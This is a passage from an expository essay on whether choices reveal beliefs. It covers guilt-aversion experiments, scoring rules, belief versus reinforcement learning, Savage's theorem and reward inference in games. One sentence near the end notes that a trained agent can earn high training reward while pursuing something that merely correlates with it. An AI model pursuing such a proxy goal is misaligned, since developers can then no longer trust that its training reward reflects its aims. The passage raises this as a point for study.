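Ederer and Stremitzer therefore varied expectations without changing the promise. A dictator sends a message, and the recipient decides whether to stay in the game. Both then learn whether the dictator's chance of being able to share is 5/6 or 1/6. The dictator alone then learns whether he can share, and if he can, he chooses how much. Sharing fully gives him $10 and the recipient $12, while sharing nothing gives him $14 and her nothing.

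A recipient who is sure that the dictator will share fully if he can expects 12 × 5/6 = $10 in the first case and 12 × 1/6 = $2 in the second. A dictator who can share has the same options and has made the same promise in both cases, but keeping everything would disappoint her by $10 in the first and $2 in the second. Because chance sets the probability, his character can't explain why he thinks she expects more in one case. He also can't avoid blame by pretending to have been unlucky, since she learns afterwards whether he could have shared.

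Ederer and Stremitzer found that the change in expectations significantly affected whether dictators kept their promises. They propose that expectations matter only to someone who has made a promise, which would explain both their result and the two earlier failures to find an effect.

A weakness of their method is that each dictator stated a choice for both probabilities, and seeing the two side by side may suggest that they should be treated differently. For this reason, Vanberg had not asked his dictators to choose for both a switched and an unswitched partner. The effect may also be small. In 2018 Engler and colleagues used chance in a similar way to change second-order beliefs in a trust game, and found little effect on behaviour.

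### Disclosing how much the trustee cares

Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure of belief-dependent preferences in a trust game*, disclosed the trustee's preferences instead of the truster's expectations. They asked each trustee to imagine that he had been trusted and had taken all the money, and to say how much he would pay back if the truster had thought the chance of his sharing was 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent. Repayments that rise with the truster's expectation suggest guilt, and those that fall suggest reciprocity. In one group the truster saw these answers before playing, and in another she didn't.

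Trustees who care only about how the money is divided should act the same whether or not the truster has seen their answers. A guilt-averse trustee should be more likely to share if the truster has seen them, because she will then know he is prone to guilt and expect him to share, and he will know that she expects it. The 2022 working paper reports the experiment on 320 students in Milan. Guilt was the most common motive, and strongly guilt-averse trustees shared more often when the truster had seen their answers.

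The questionnaire was hypothetical, so trustees could have exaggerated their scruples to win trust. Attanasi and colleagues designed the experiment so that trustees would see no advantage in exaggerating, and the two groups gave similar answers. A harder problem is that a trustee who knows the truster has read his answers may share in order to act consistently with them. That would be closer to keeping a promise than to feeling guilty about disappointing her expectations.

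Other evidence suggests that guilt-averse people are a minority and the usual formula may not describe them correctly. In *Guilt Aversion in (New) Games*, Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval (2023) had players make a separate choice for each belief another participant might hold. They classified 26 per cent of the players as guilt-averse and under 5 per cent as averse to inequality. The guilt-averse players responded even to the beliefs of participants whose money was not at stake, whereas in the usual formula a person can be let down only by getting less than she expected.

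### Paying for honest answers

The beliefs discussed so far have mostly been second-order. Experimenters have more often asked about first-order beliefs, such as the truster's probability *p* that the trustee will share. They usually pay for accurate answers, and the payment formula matters.

Suppose the truster believes that *p* is 0.6. If she reports a probability *r* and receives *r* dollars if he shares and 1 − *r* dollars if he doesn't, she expects 0.6*r* + 0.4(1 − *r*) = 0.4 + 0.2*r*. This is highest at *r* = 1, so she should claim to be certain. A scoring rule is a formula that sets the payment from the report and the outcome, and it is proper if a person who maximises her expected payment does best by telling the truth. The most common proper rule, the quadratic one, pays 1 − (1 − *r*)² if he shares and 1 − *r*² if he doesn't:

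| Report | Payment if he shares | Payment if he grabs | Expected payment when *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |

The expected loss from a false report is (*r* − *p*)², so the truster maximizes her expected payment by reporting truthfully. But an error of ten points costs her only one cent out of a dollar, which gives her little reason to think hard about the exact number. A report of 0.5 also guarantees 75 cents, so a truster who dislikes risk may move her answer towards 0.5. To address this, Hossain and Okui proposed in 2013 to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of in money. Whatever her attitude to risk, she wants the best chance of the prize, and an honest report gives her that. When they tested this on people who knew the true probabilities, the reports were closer to the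 truth than under the ordinary quadratic rule.

Paying for both the move and the report also lets participants hedge. A truster who has trusted could report a low probability that her partner will share, so that she earns something if he grabs. Schotter and Trevino describe a coordination game in which about 33 per cent of participants hedged when they were paid for both tasks, compared with 15 per cent when they were paid for only one. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the same researchers found no sign of hedging.

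### How often do people act on the beliefs they state?

Once a truster has stated her *p*, an experimenter can check whether her move is a best response to it. Schotter and Trevino collect results from such checks. Nyarko and Schotter (2002) had pairs play a two-option game for 60 rounds and state their beliefs in every round. Rey-Biel (2009) used three-option games, which people played only once. Some were constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Danz, Fehr and Kübler (2012) repeated a three-option game.

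| Experiment | Best responses to the stated belief | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nyarko and Schotter | 75% | 50% |
| Rey-Biel, constant-sum games | 69.4% | 33% |
| Rey-Biel, other games | 64.9% | 33% |
| Danz and colleagues | 63% | 33% |

The last column assumes that one option is best and that a random player picks each option equally often. Chance rates matter for comparisons, since Rey-Biel's players have a lower rate of best responses than Nyarko and Schotter's but are further above chance in the constant-sum games. In a hide-and-seek game, Manski and Neri (2013) found that 89 per cent of choices were best responses, but random choices would have scored 73 per cent because many players had stated beliefs that made both options equally good. Without those cases, the rate was 81 per cent, against 50 per cent by chance. Choices fitted second-order beliefs less often, at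 57 per cent, with chance again at 50 per cent.

Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) found less evidence that people act on their stated beliefs, using 14 games with three options each. They estimated which beliefs would best explain people's choices and, separately, which would best explain their reports, allowing for mistakes in both. In most of the games, they rejected the hypothesis that the two sets of beliefs were the same. People may form a different view of their opponent when they choose than when someone asks what they believe.

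Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, offer a possible reason. A player may feel drawn to a move without being aware of any belief behind it, so when an experimenter asks for her belief, the player has to estimate it much as an outside observer would. In their repeated game, beliefs they inferred from the opponent's past moves could predict a player's choices better than the beliefs she stated.

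Rutström and Wilcox also found that asking players what they expect their opponent to do can change how they play. In their game, one player in each pair could win 19 units with one option but at most 1 with the other. These players behaved differently when they had to report probabilities in each round under a quadratic scoring rule, while their opponents, whose payoffs were more even, did not. Rutström and Wilcox suspect that the question made players think about the opponent when they would otherwise have gone for the large prize. Nyarko and Schotter, and Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, detected no such effect in their games.

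### Changing the belief and nothing else

A high rate of best responses has the same weakness as Charness and Dufwenberg's correlation. A truster who trusts out of habit may afterwards report whatever probability makes her choice look sensible. To test whether a belief guides a choice, an experimenter has to change the belief, confirm the change with a separate measurement, and keep the options, the payoffs and anything else the player might care about the same. If the belief changes but the choice doesn't, either the player doesn't act on that belief or the change was too small to alter her choice.

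## Can an agent learn to respond to others without beliefs about them?

The reinforcement-learning agent that played the truster adapted to the trustees it met, although nothing in its training required it to forecast what they would do. People who play a game many times might learn the same way. Economists have compared this kind of learning with learning that involves forecasting the opponent's moves, and have found the two surprisingly hard to distinguish.

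### Two learners in one game

Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, used this game. The learner's payoff comes first:

| | Opponent: Green | Opponent: Red |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner: Green** | 6, 2 | 3, 5 |
| **Learner: Red** | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |

The learner wants to match the opponent's colour, and the opponent wants to avoid a match. In the only Nash equilibrium, each plays Green with probability 0.4.

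In fictitious play, the learner counts the opponent's past moves, uses the proportions as its forecast of the next move, and best-responds to that forecast. If the learner gives Green a probability of *g*, then playing Green is worth 6*g* + 3(1 − *g*) = 3 + 3*g* and playing Red is worth 3*g* + 5(1 − *g*) = 5 − 2*g*. Green is better when *g* is above 0.4.

Reinforcement learning uses only the learner's own payoffs. *Comparing Learning Models with Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets* (Nyarko and Schotter, 2000) describes a version by Ido Erev and Alvin Roth in which each of two actions has a strength. After each round, the learner adds its payoff to the strength of the action it took and leaves the other strength unchanged. It then picks each action with a probability proportional to that action's strength.

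Suppose the opponent plays Red, Red, Red, Green, Red. The fictitious player starts as though it had already seen one Green and one Red, and the reinforcement learner starts with a strength of 4 for each action. The reinforcement learner's moves are partly random, so the table shows one possible run. Each row shows the learner's quantities before it moves.

| Round | Opponent plays | Forecast of Green | Expected payoff: Green / Red | Fictitious player's move and payoff | Strength: Green / Red | Probability of Green | Reinforcement learner's move and payoff |
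|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 0.50 | 4.50 / 4.00 | Green, 3 | 4 / 4 | 0.50 | Green, 3 |
| 2 | Red | 0.33 | 4.00 / 4.33 | Red, 5 | 7 / 4 | 0.64 | Green, 3 |
| 3 | Red | 0.25 | 3.75 / 4.50 | Red, 5 | 10 / 4 | 0.71 | Red, 5 |
| 4 | Green | 0.20 | 3.60 / 4.60 | Red, 3 | 10 / 9 | 0.53 | Green, 6 |
| 5 | Red | 0.33 | 4.00 / 4.33 | Red, 5 | 16 / 9 | 0.64 | Green, 3 |
| After 5 | | 0.29 | 3.86 / 4.43 | | 19 / 9 | 0.68 | |

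Both learners play Green in the first round and get 3. The fictitious player has now seen another Red, so it switches to Red. The reinforcement learner becomes more likely to play Green, because 3 is a positive payoff and its rule ignores the 5 it would have got by playing Red.

A fictitious player's forecast is a first-order belief, at least in form, and the player uses it to choose its actions. But the belief is very simple. It comes from counts of the opponent's past actions, which contain nothing about what the opponent expects, so a fictitious player has no second-order belief and could not be guilt-averse, whatever its payoffs.

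### One formula for both

Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games*, put both rules into a single formula, known as EWA. Each action has an attraction *A*, and the learner also keeps a number *N*, which measures how much experience lies behind the attractions. After round *t* it updates them as follows:

*N*(*t*) = *ρ* × *N*(*t* − 1) + 1

*A*(*t*) = [*φ* × *N*(*t* − 1) × *A*(*t* − 1) + *w* × payoff] / *N*(*t*)

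The payoff here is what the action earned, or would have earned, against the opponent's actual move. The weight *w* is 1 for the action the learner took and *δ* for every other action. So *δ* measures how heavily the learner weighs forgone payoffs, the payoffs it would have got from other actions. The parameters *φ* and *ρ* control how quickly old attractions and experience fade.

| Rule | *δ* | *φ* | *ρ* |
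|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement, as in the table above | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fictitious play | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best response to the opponent's last move | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Camerer and Ho's estimates for people | about 0.5 | 0.8 to 1 | 0 to *φ* |

When *δ* and *ρ* are 0 and *N* starts at 1, *N* stays at 1 and the formula adds each payoff to the attraction of the action that produced it. If *φ* is below 1, the learner gradually forgets past payoffs. When *δ* is 1 and *ρ* equals *φ*, the attractions are exactly the expected payoffs of a player who forecasts the opponent's next move from past moves, with older moves counting for less if *φ* is below 1.

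The formula can reproduce fictitious play without containing a forecast because an expected payoff under fictitious play is an average over past rounds. After the five rounds above, the fictitious player has counted two Greens and five Reds, including the two imaginary moves it started with. The expected payoff of Green is (2 × 6 + 5 × 3) / 7 = 3.86, which is what Green would have earned on average over those seven moves. A learner can update that average without counting the opponent's moves. Its attractions start at 4.5 for Green and 4 for Red, and *N* starts at 2. When the opponent plays Red, the attraction of Green becomes (2 × 4.5 + 3) / 3 = 4 and that of Red becomes (2 × 4 + 5) / 3 = 4.33, as in the second row of the table.

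The two learners make the same choices, but one forecasts the opponent and the other keeps a running score for each of its own actions, including the action it didn't take. On the as-if reading, they choose alike and so have the same beliefs. An observer could calculate the forecast from the score, since in this game *g* is always (attraction of Green − 3) / 3.

The two learners behave differently if the payoffs change. Suppose that after round 5 somebody tells them both that playing Green against Red now pays 8 instead of 3. The forecaster can combine the new payoff with its old forecast of 0.29. Green is now worth 7.43 and Red 4.43, so it switches to Green immediately. The learner that has stored only the scores 3.86 and 4.43 keeps playing Red. If the opponent also keeps playing Red, this learner needs two more rounds before its score for Green overtakes its score for Red. The forecaster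 could reuse its information about the opponent because it had stored that information separately from the payoffs, whereas the other learner had already merged the two in its scores.

Camerer and Ho's estimates from three sets of experimental data place people between the two rules. A *δ* of about 0.5 means that a payoff someone missed affects her next choice about half as much as one she received. Camerer and Ho generally rejected both special cases, though belief models did better in some constant-sum games (the game above is constant-sum). In their 1997 working paper, reinforcement often fitted the estimation data better than belief models did, but predicted new data worse.

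### The same path on average

Hopkins (2002), in *Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games*, showed that the two kinds of learner in the table are much more alike than they look, even though they moved in opposite directions after the first round. He compared reinforcement learning with occasional experiments and stochastic fictitious play, in which the player forecasts as before and is more likely to choose the better action but doesn't always do so. In both models, the average change in the player's choice probabilities follows a version of the replicator dynamic, an equation biologists use to describe how types that reproduce faster than average spread through a population.

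Let *x* be the learner's probability of playing Green, and let *u*(G) and *u*(R) be the average payoffs of Green and Red against the opponent's current behaviour. Under the replicator dynamic, *x* changes at a rate proportional to

*x*(1 − *x*) × [*u*(G) − *u*(R)]

The reinforcement learner follows this path on average, though a single round can push it the wrong way. Suppose the opponent is certain to play Red in round 1. If the learner chooses Green, it gets 3 and its probability of Green rises from 0.5 to 7/11 = 0.64. If it chooses Red, it gets 5 and that probability falls to 4/13 = 0.31. The average of the two is 0.47, a shift towards Red, because the better action's strength increases more. When the sum of the two strengths, *Q*, is large compared with the payoffs, the average change is close to the replicator expression divided by *Q*.

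For the stochastic fictitious player, suppose that *x* is given by the logit rule, 1 / (1 + e^(−*λ*(*A*(G) − *A*(R)))), where *λ* measures how strongly it favours the action with the higher attraction. Its average change is then approximately

*x*(1 − *x*) × {*λ*[*u*(G) − *u*(R)] − ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))} / *N*

The first term in the braces is the replicator dynamic again. The logarithm is zero when *x* is 0.5 and grows as *x* approaches 0 or 1, so it pulls the learner back towards the middle. This is the "perturbation" in what Hopkins calls a perturbed replicator dynamic. Experimenting affects the reinforcement learner similarly, since it stops either probability from reaching zero.

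In many games, the two rules therefore have the same long-run behaviour. Hopkins also found that if a mixed equilibrium, such as playing Green with probability 0.4, is locally stable under stochastic fictitious play, it is also locally stable under the perturbed reinforcement rule.

The rules differ mainly in speed, with stochastic fictitious play learning faster. The two expressions suggest why. In this game *Q* grows by about 4 a round and *N* by 1, so with *λ* = 1 the fictitious player's steps are eventually about four times as large. But speed is a weak sign of belief, because it also depends on *λ* and the starting values, neither of which an observer knows. A forecaster that hardly responds to its forecasts could learn as slowly as a reinforcement learner.

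Describing a rule by its average motion can also leave out much of its behavior. *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, by Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, compares three rules that all become the replicator dynamic as their steps become infinitely small. With steps of ordinary size, the rules can behave in drastically different ways, even in symmetric games with two players and two actions.

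### Recovering the rule from the choices

An experimenter can see each player's moves in order, not just averages. Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, tested whether this is enough to identify a player's learning rule. He simulated players whose rules he knew, treated their moves as experimental data, and applied four statistical methods that economists used for this purpose. With all four, he found it difficult to tell which rule had produced the data. In a later paper, *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, Salmon says the usual tests have low power, meaning that they seldom reject a wrong model. His experiments in that paper suggest a further complication, that people may change their rule as they play.

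More data would help. Xie (2019), in *Monetary Payoff and Utility Function in Adaptive Learning Models*, points out that Salmon simulated 40 subjects, a usual number at the time, but some later experiments had about 1,000. In Xie's simulations, that many subjects were enough to recover the parameters of a general model that includes EWA.

But Xie also shows that a wrong assumption about utility can distort the estimates. He simulated risk-averse players, then analysed their moves as if their utility were equal to their money. The players gave a weight of 0.5 to forgone payoffs lower than what they had received and 0.8 to those at least as high, but the estimated weights were 1.76 and 0.52. An economist who trusted these estimates would think the players were more affected by the lower payoffs they had avoided than by the payoffs they received. Xie also cites work by Nathaniel Wilcox showing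 that treating players as identical when they differ biases the results in favour of reinforcement learning.

Nyarko and Schotter asked people before each move what they believed their opponent would do. The moves were best responses to these stated beliefs 75 per cent of the time, but to fictitious-play forecasts only about 55 per cent of the time, little better than chance. The stated beliefs were very different from fictitious-play forecasts. They changed by 0.28 on average from one round to the next, while a forecast based on counts of past moves soon settles down.

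Nyarko and Schotter then fitted several models to each player's choices. The score below is the average squared difference between the probability a model assigned to Red and the player's actual choice, with Red counted as 1 and Green as 0. Lower scores are better, and a model that always assigned Red a probability of 0.5 would score 0.25.

| Model | Same opponent for 60 rounds | New opponent each round |
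|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs | 0.126 | 0.121 |
| EWA | 0.198 | 0.171 |
| Fictitious play | 0.228 | 0.198 |
| Reinforcement | 0.247 | 0.235 |

With a fixed opponent, the reinforcement model was barely better than a coin toss. The stated-belief model beat EWA for 22 of the 28 players, even though EWA had more adjustable parameters. Without the stated beliefs, the conclusion would have been reversed, because the best model that calculated beliefs from the opponent's past moves beat EWA for only 5 of the 28. In their 2000 paper, Nyarko and Schotter argue that earlier comparisons had been unfair to belief models because researchers had used a poor substitute for players' beliefs, while reinforcement models need only payoffs, which the experimenter can see.

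This is the best evidence in this literature that people's play depends on more than the past payoffs of their actions. It is less decisive about whether their beliefs cause their moves. The stated-belief model uses what the player reports just before each move, while its rivals use only the history of play. And if players chose a move first and then reported a belief to justify it, that belief would also predict the move very well.

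Nyarko and Schotter consider this possibility. They reply that if players were secretly using fictitious play and inventing beliefs to match, their moves would fit the fictitious-play forecasts as well as the stated ones, and often they didn't. That rules out one hidden rule but not others. It is also a little awkward that the stated beliefs were slightly worse than fictitious play at predicting opponents. They earned players $4.26 on average under the quadratic scoring rule, and the fictitious-play forecasts would have earned $4.43. (With a linear scoring rule, the stated beliefs did better.)

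Rutström and Wilcox found that, in one game, asking players for their beliefs changed how they played and made belief-learning models fit better. Some of these players may have learned by forecasting partly because the experimenter kept asking them for forecasts.

### Adding a constant to every payoff

A more direct way to tell the rules apart, from Xie's paper, is to add the same amount to every payoff in the game. This doesn't change which action is better against any forecast, so a player who learns only by forecasting should behave as before. In the game above, adding 10 to every payoff raises the fictitious player's first-round values from 4.5 to 14.5 for Green and from 4 to 14 for Red, and the player still picks Green.

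The reinforcement learner is affected because only the action it takes gets the extra 10. After playing Green in round 1, it adds 13 to Green's strength instead of 3. Its probability of playing Green again is 17/21 = 0.81, compared with 0.64 in the original game. A reinforcement rule needs a dividing line between success and failure, and adding a constant moves the payoffs relative to that line. In the original game, even the worst payoff, 3, counted as a success.

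Xie proves that, under the logit rule, adding a constant to utility leaves choice probabilities unchanged only if the learner updates chosen and unchosen actions with equal weights. Forgone payoffs must count fully, and old attractions must fade at the same rate for both kinds of action. When he fitted his general model to data from two earlier experiments, the players did not meet this condition, because the attractions of unchosen actions faded faster. This is an inference from the fitted model, since neither experiment added a constant to players' payoffs.

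Adding a constant to people's payments would be harder to interpret than it sounds, because the theorem is about utility, not money, and an extra $10 a round may make a person care less about a difference of $2. An experimenter who trains an artificial agent can add the constant to the reward itself.

If the agent then learns differently, it does not learn purely by forecasting, but it could still have forecasts, like a learner who forecasts but also favours actions that have brought it high payoffs. If it learns in the same way as before, it may still have no forecast. The learner that keeps a running score for each action passes the test perfectly, because it counts forgone payoffs in full.

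### Can players learn to predict each other?

Even when a learner does forecast, its forecasts may be a poor version of the beliefs in game theory. A fictitious player's are, because it treats its opponent as drawing every move from the same fixed distribution. If the opponent alternates between Green and Red, a fictitious player that started with equal counts never gives Green a probability below 0.5, so it plays Green in every round and earns 4.5 on average. A player who noticed the pattern could match every move and earn an average of 5.5.

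To notice patterns, a player needs beliefs about strategies, which specify what the opponent will do after every possible history. Suppose she starts with a probability of 0.98 that the opponent tosses a coin each round, 0.01 that he alternates starting with Green, and 0.01 that he always plays Red. If he then alternates for ten rounds, the coin had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing that sequence. By Bayes' rule, her belief that he is alternating rises from 0.01 to 0.91. But if she had started by giving alternation a probability of zero, she would have gone on believing in the coin no matter how long he alternated.

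Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that this kind of learning can lead players to equilibrium. In their setting, players repeat a game forever, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and best-respond to them. If the players' priors satisfy a certain condition, they eventually predict each other's future play almost correctly, and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. According to a forum post, *fixed points in mortal population games*, this condition, often called a grain of truth, requires each player to give a positive prior probability to any set of histories that actually has a positive chance of occurring. The player above violated this condition by ruling out alternation.

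No prior lets a player learn to predict every opponent, so even a cautious player can't give some probability to everything in the sense such priors require. Nachbar's 1996 draft of *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* explains why. For any rule that forecasts an opponent's choice between Left and Right, there is an opponent who plays Left whenever the rule gives Left a probability of at most one half, and Right otherwise. The rule's forecast is then wrong by at least one half in every round.

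She might still manage with a more modest prior that covers every reasonably simple strategy. Nachbar's theorem concerns this case. Suppose each player has a repertoire of strategies, and the repertoires don't favour any particular equilibrium. For example, if a repertoire contains a strategy, it also contains the same strategy with its moves relabelled, and both players' repertoires follow the same principles. Ideally, each player could learn to predict any strategy in the other's repertoire and would also have a best response in her own. No beliefs make this possible for both players if both are sufficiently impatient and neither has a strategy that is always at least as good as any other. In some games, including matching pennies, it is impossible however patient they are.

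In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and player 1 wins a penny if the coins match and loses one if they don't. Let *s* be a deterministic strategy in player 1's repertoire. Player 2 could mismatch him in every round by working out what *s* will show and showing the other side. This strategy, *s*′, only reverses the choices of *s*, so it is as simple as *s* and belongs in player 2's repertoire. If player 1 could learn to predict *s*′, he would not keep losing to it, because he could start matching or at least toss his coin and break even. So *s* can be his best strategy only if he is so convinced that player 2 will not use *s*′ that he could not learn to predict it. Randomizing doesn't avoid this problem, because if a random strategy is a best response, so is every deterministic strategy it mixes.

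The conflict is easier to see with repertoires limited by memory. Suppose each player expects the other to use a strategy that depends only on the previous round, and gives some probability to each such strategy in a suitable list. Each can learn to predict any strategy on the list. But to use these predictions, a player has to remember enough of the game to work out which strategy she is facing, and a strategy that remembers that much is not on the list. The published version of Nachbar (1997) summarises the result: each player will choose a strategy that the opponent was certain would not be played.

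Nachbar claims only that caution and good reasoning don't guarantee successful learning, not that learning must fail in practice. Players may need roughly compatible expectations before they start. The players in his theorem still have beliefs, since each has a probability distribution over what the other will do, updates it correctly and acts on it. But the distribution leaves out what the other is really doing, so a player can have beliefs in the full game-theoretic sense and keep predicting badly. A learner that only keeps scores for its own actions, by contrast, can respond very well to a steady opponent.

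## Does a policy reveal what the agent believes?

The learners in the last section were still changing as they played, and an observer could see only the moves they happened to make. Suppose instead that training is over and we know the whole policy. For anything the agent could observe, we can look up the probability of each action, so we can find out how it would respond to any payoffs or any message. Nobody has such complete data about a person. On the as-if reading, nothing else could count as evidence about the agent's beliefs, so the policy ought to determine what they are.

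### Savage's theorem

The best reason to think that choices can reveal beliefs is a theorem Savage published in 1954. He imagined a person who ranks acts, each of which has a definite consequence in every possible state of the world. Betting on rain, for example, wins a prize in the states where it rains and nothing in the others. Savage proved that if her rankings are consistent in certain ways, there is a probability for each event and a utility for each consequence such that she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. One requirement, as Baccelli (2015) explains in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, is that changing the size of the prize must not change which event she would rather bet on. Under the theorem, her probabilities are unique, and so are her utilities, apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit.

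But the probabilities are unique only if we assume that a prize is worth the same to her in every state. Suppose she can bet on state 1 or state 2 for the same prize, and she chooses state 1. If the prize is worth the same in both states, she must think state 1 is at least as likely as state 2, and she might give it probability 0.6. But she could give it probability 0.3 if winning in state 1 is worth more than 7/3 as much to her as winning in state 2. If it is worth three times as much, betting on state 1 is worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and betting on state 2 is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.

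Further bets with different prizes would narrow down the possibilities, but they could never separate these two people:

| | Belief: state 1 / state 2 | Value of the prize: state 1 / state 2 | Belief × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.6 / 0.4 | 1 / 1 | 0.6 / 0.4 |
| Second person | 0.3 / 0.7 | 2 / 0.57 | 0.6 / 0.4 |

Only the products in the last column affect their choices, so they make the same choices among all possible acts. The same is true for any belief that gives every state some probability. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) proves this in one line. If we replace the probability *p* of each state with *q* and multiply the utilities in that state by *p*/*q*, every expected utility stays the same. We could therefore attribute the same beliefs to everyone who satisfies Savage's axioms and explain all the differences between them by their utilities.

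The truster who trusted with a belief of 0.6 has a double of this kind. The double thinks the trustee has only a 0.3 chance of sharing, but money is worth twice as much to her as to the original truster if he is a sharer, and 4/7 as much if he isn't. Trusting is worth 0.3 × 20 = 6 to her, and staying out is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2.86 = 5, the same as for the original truster.

Jacques Drèze noticed the problem in 1961. Aumann (1987) sketched the best-known example in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. A Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. We want to learn from his bets how likely he thinks the operation is to succeed, but money may mean less to him if she dies. If he thinks she has an even chance of surviving, and her death would halve the value of every sum to him, he will bet as though her chance were two-thirds.

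Some changes of this kind would show up in his bets. In one of Baccelli's variations, Mr Smith would become more cautious as a widower, so that a sum *x* is worth *x* to him if she lives and √*x* if she dies. Suppose he chooses between a bet on her death, which has a probability of 1/2, and a bet on an event that has a probability of 1/10 and can happen only if she lives. For a prize of 100, the bets are worth 5 and 10, so he prefers the second. For a prize of 9, they are worth 1.5 and 0.9, so he prefers the first. Which event he would rather bet on depends on the size of the prize, and this breaks Savage's rule, though a plain halving would break no rule.

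Choices may not even show whether someone thinks an event is possible. Baccelli imagines an election expert who expects a particular candidate to win, but thinks this would be such a disaster that she wouldn't care about money afterwards. She has no reason to bet on him at any odds, and neither does someone who is sure he will lose.

One remedy is to ask what she would choose if the probabilities were different. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) requires her actual preferences to be consistent with those she would have under a hypothetical probability distribution. If both states had a probability of one half, the first person in the table would be indifferent between the two bets and the second would much prefer the bet on state 1. However, according to *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, the 1983 system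 depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probabilities and doesn't guarantee a unique belief, although an earlier system by Karni and Schmeidler does guarantee one.

Baccelli argues that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices. If we tell a trained agent, such as a language model, that the odds are even and look up its bet, we can infer how it values the prizes only by assuming that it believes those odds, so we are still relying on more than its choices.

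### Explaining any policy at all

So far, the agent's choices have at least had to be consistent, but that requirement disappears if its utility can depend on what it has just observed. For any policy, we can give the agent a utility of 1 for doing what the policy does after each observation and 0 for doing anything else. The policy then maximises expected utility under every possible belief, so attributing a belief to the agent doesn't help explain the policy.

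To rule this out, an observer must require that utility depends only on outcomes, such as sums of money, and that an outcome has the same value whatever the agent observed beforehand. Some policies then have no explanation. Suppose an agent playing the truster trusts when staying out pays 7 but not when it pays 5, with the same information about the trustee. If the agent cares only about money, the first choice requires a belief of at least 0.7 and the second a belief of at most 0.5. The observer must also require beliefs to change by Bayes' rule, since otherwise the agent could have a new belief to suit every observation. The copy of Qwen3-32B that sent more money after ten exploitative exchanges than after three would fail this requirement. The observer must also assume that an outcome has the same value in every state, to avoid the problem of the two bettors.

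The assumptions become harder to defend if the agent can also make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's biases, including any false beliefs. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that leads from one to the other, so even an observer who knows the policy perfectly can't exclude any reward function. Here are three explanations of a trustee who always grabs:

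| Planner | Reward for grabbing / sharing |
|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 / 0 |
| Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 / 0 |
| Grabs, whatever the rewards | 0 / 0 |

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Every explanation has to reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Explanations like the three in the table add only a few instructions to that program, so they are among the simplest available. A sensible account of the agent's aims and biases is probably longer. It also has an opposite that is about equally simple, because reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the policy unchanged.

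This argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this, and argue only that it won't happen in a reasonable language, though nobody has defined what makes a language reasonable. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about the agent's rewards or its rationality, which the observer can't infer from its behaviour. For a trained agent, the obvious assumption is that it wants the reward its developers trained it on. This is often a good guess, but an agent can earn high rewards in training by pursuing something that merely correlates with reward.

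### Recovering rewards in games

In a game with other players, an agent's actions depend on their behaviour as well as on its own reward. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it, as when rangers choose where to patrol and poachers choose where to hunt. The follower usually picks the better option but sometimes makes mistakes. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, a leader who sees the follower respond to only one policy can't learn enough about the follower's reward to choose a good policy, even from infinitely many observations.

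This is because the follower's responses depend only on its average reward against that policy. Suppose the rangers patrol the north on half of all days and the south on the other half. One poacher gets 10 from a certain site when the rangers are in the north and 0 when they are in the south, and another poacher's rewards are reversed. Both get 5 on average, so they visit the site equally often. If the rangers start patrolling the north every day, the first poacher's average reward there rises to 10 and the second's falls to 0.

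So the leader should vary its own policy to learn the follower's reward. Bergerault and colleagues give a method for choosing informative policies. With it, the leader's loss from misjudging the reward shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, which is close to the best possible rate. But to recover the reward, they assume that the follower knows the leader's policy, so they take the follower's beliefs as given.

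*Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar assumption. A moderator privately recommends an action to each player and sees whether the player follows it. Players know how the moderator draws its recommendations, and this determines what they believe about one another. The moderator can't fully recover a player's utilities if she always switches to her best action. But if she sometimes switches to any action at least as good as the recommended one, the moderator learns how each action compares with the recommendation, which is enough to recover her utilities up to transformations that don't affect strategy.

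One of these transformations, which matters for psychological games, adds to a player's payoff an amount that depends only on what the other players do. The player can't change that amount by acting differently, so a trustee who is delighted to be trusted can have exactly the same policy as one who is indifferent to it. Alanqary and colleagues also note that a player who is indifferent between all outcomes could rationally do anything, so observing an equilibrium never rules out that nobody cares what happens. Unexpected recommendations help because they show how players respond away from equilibrium.

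### One message, three explanations

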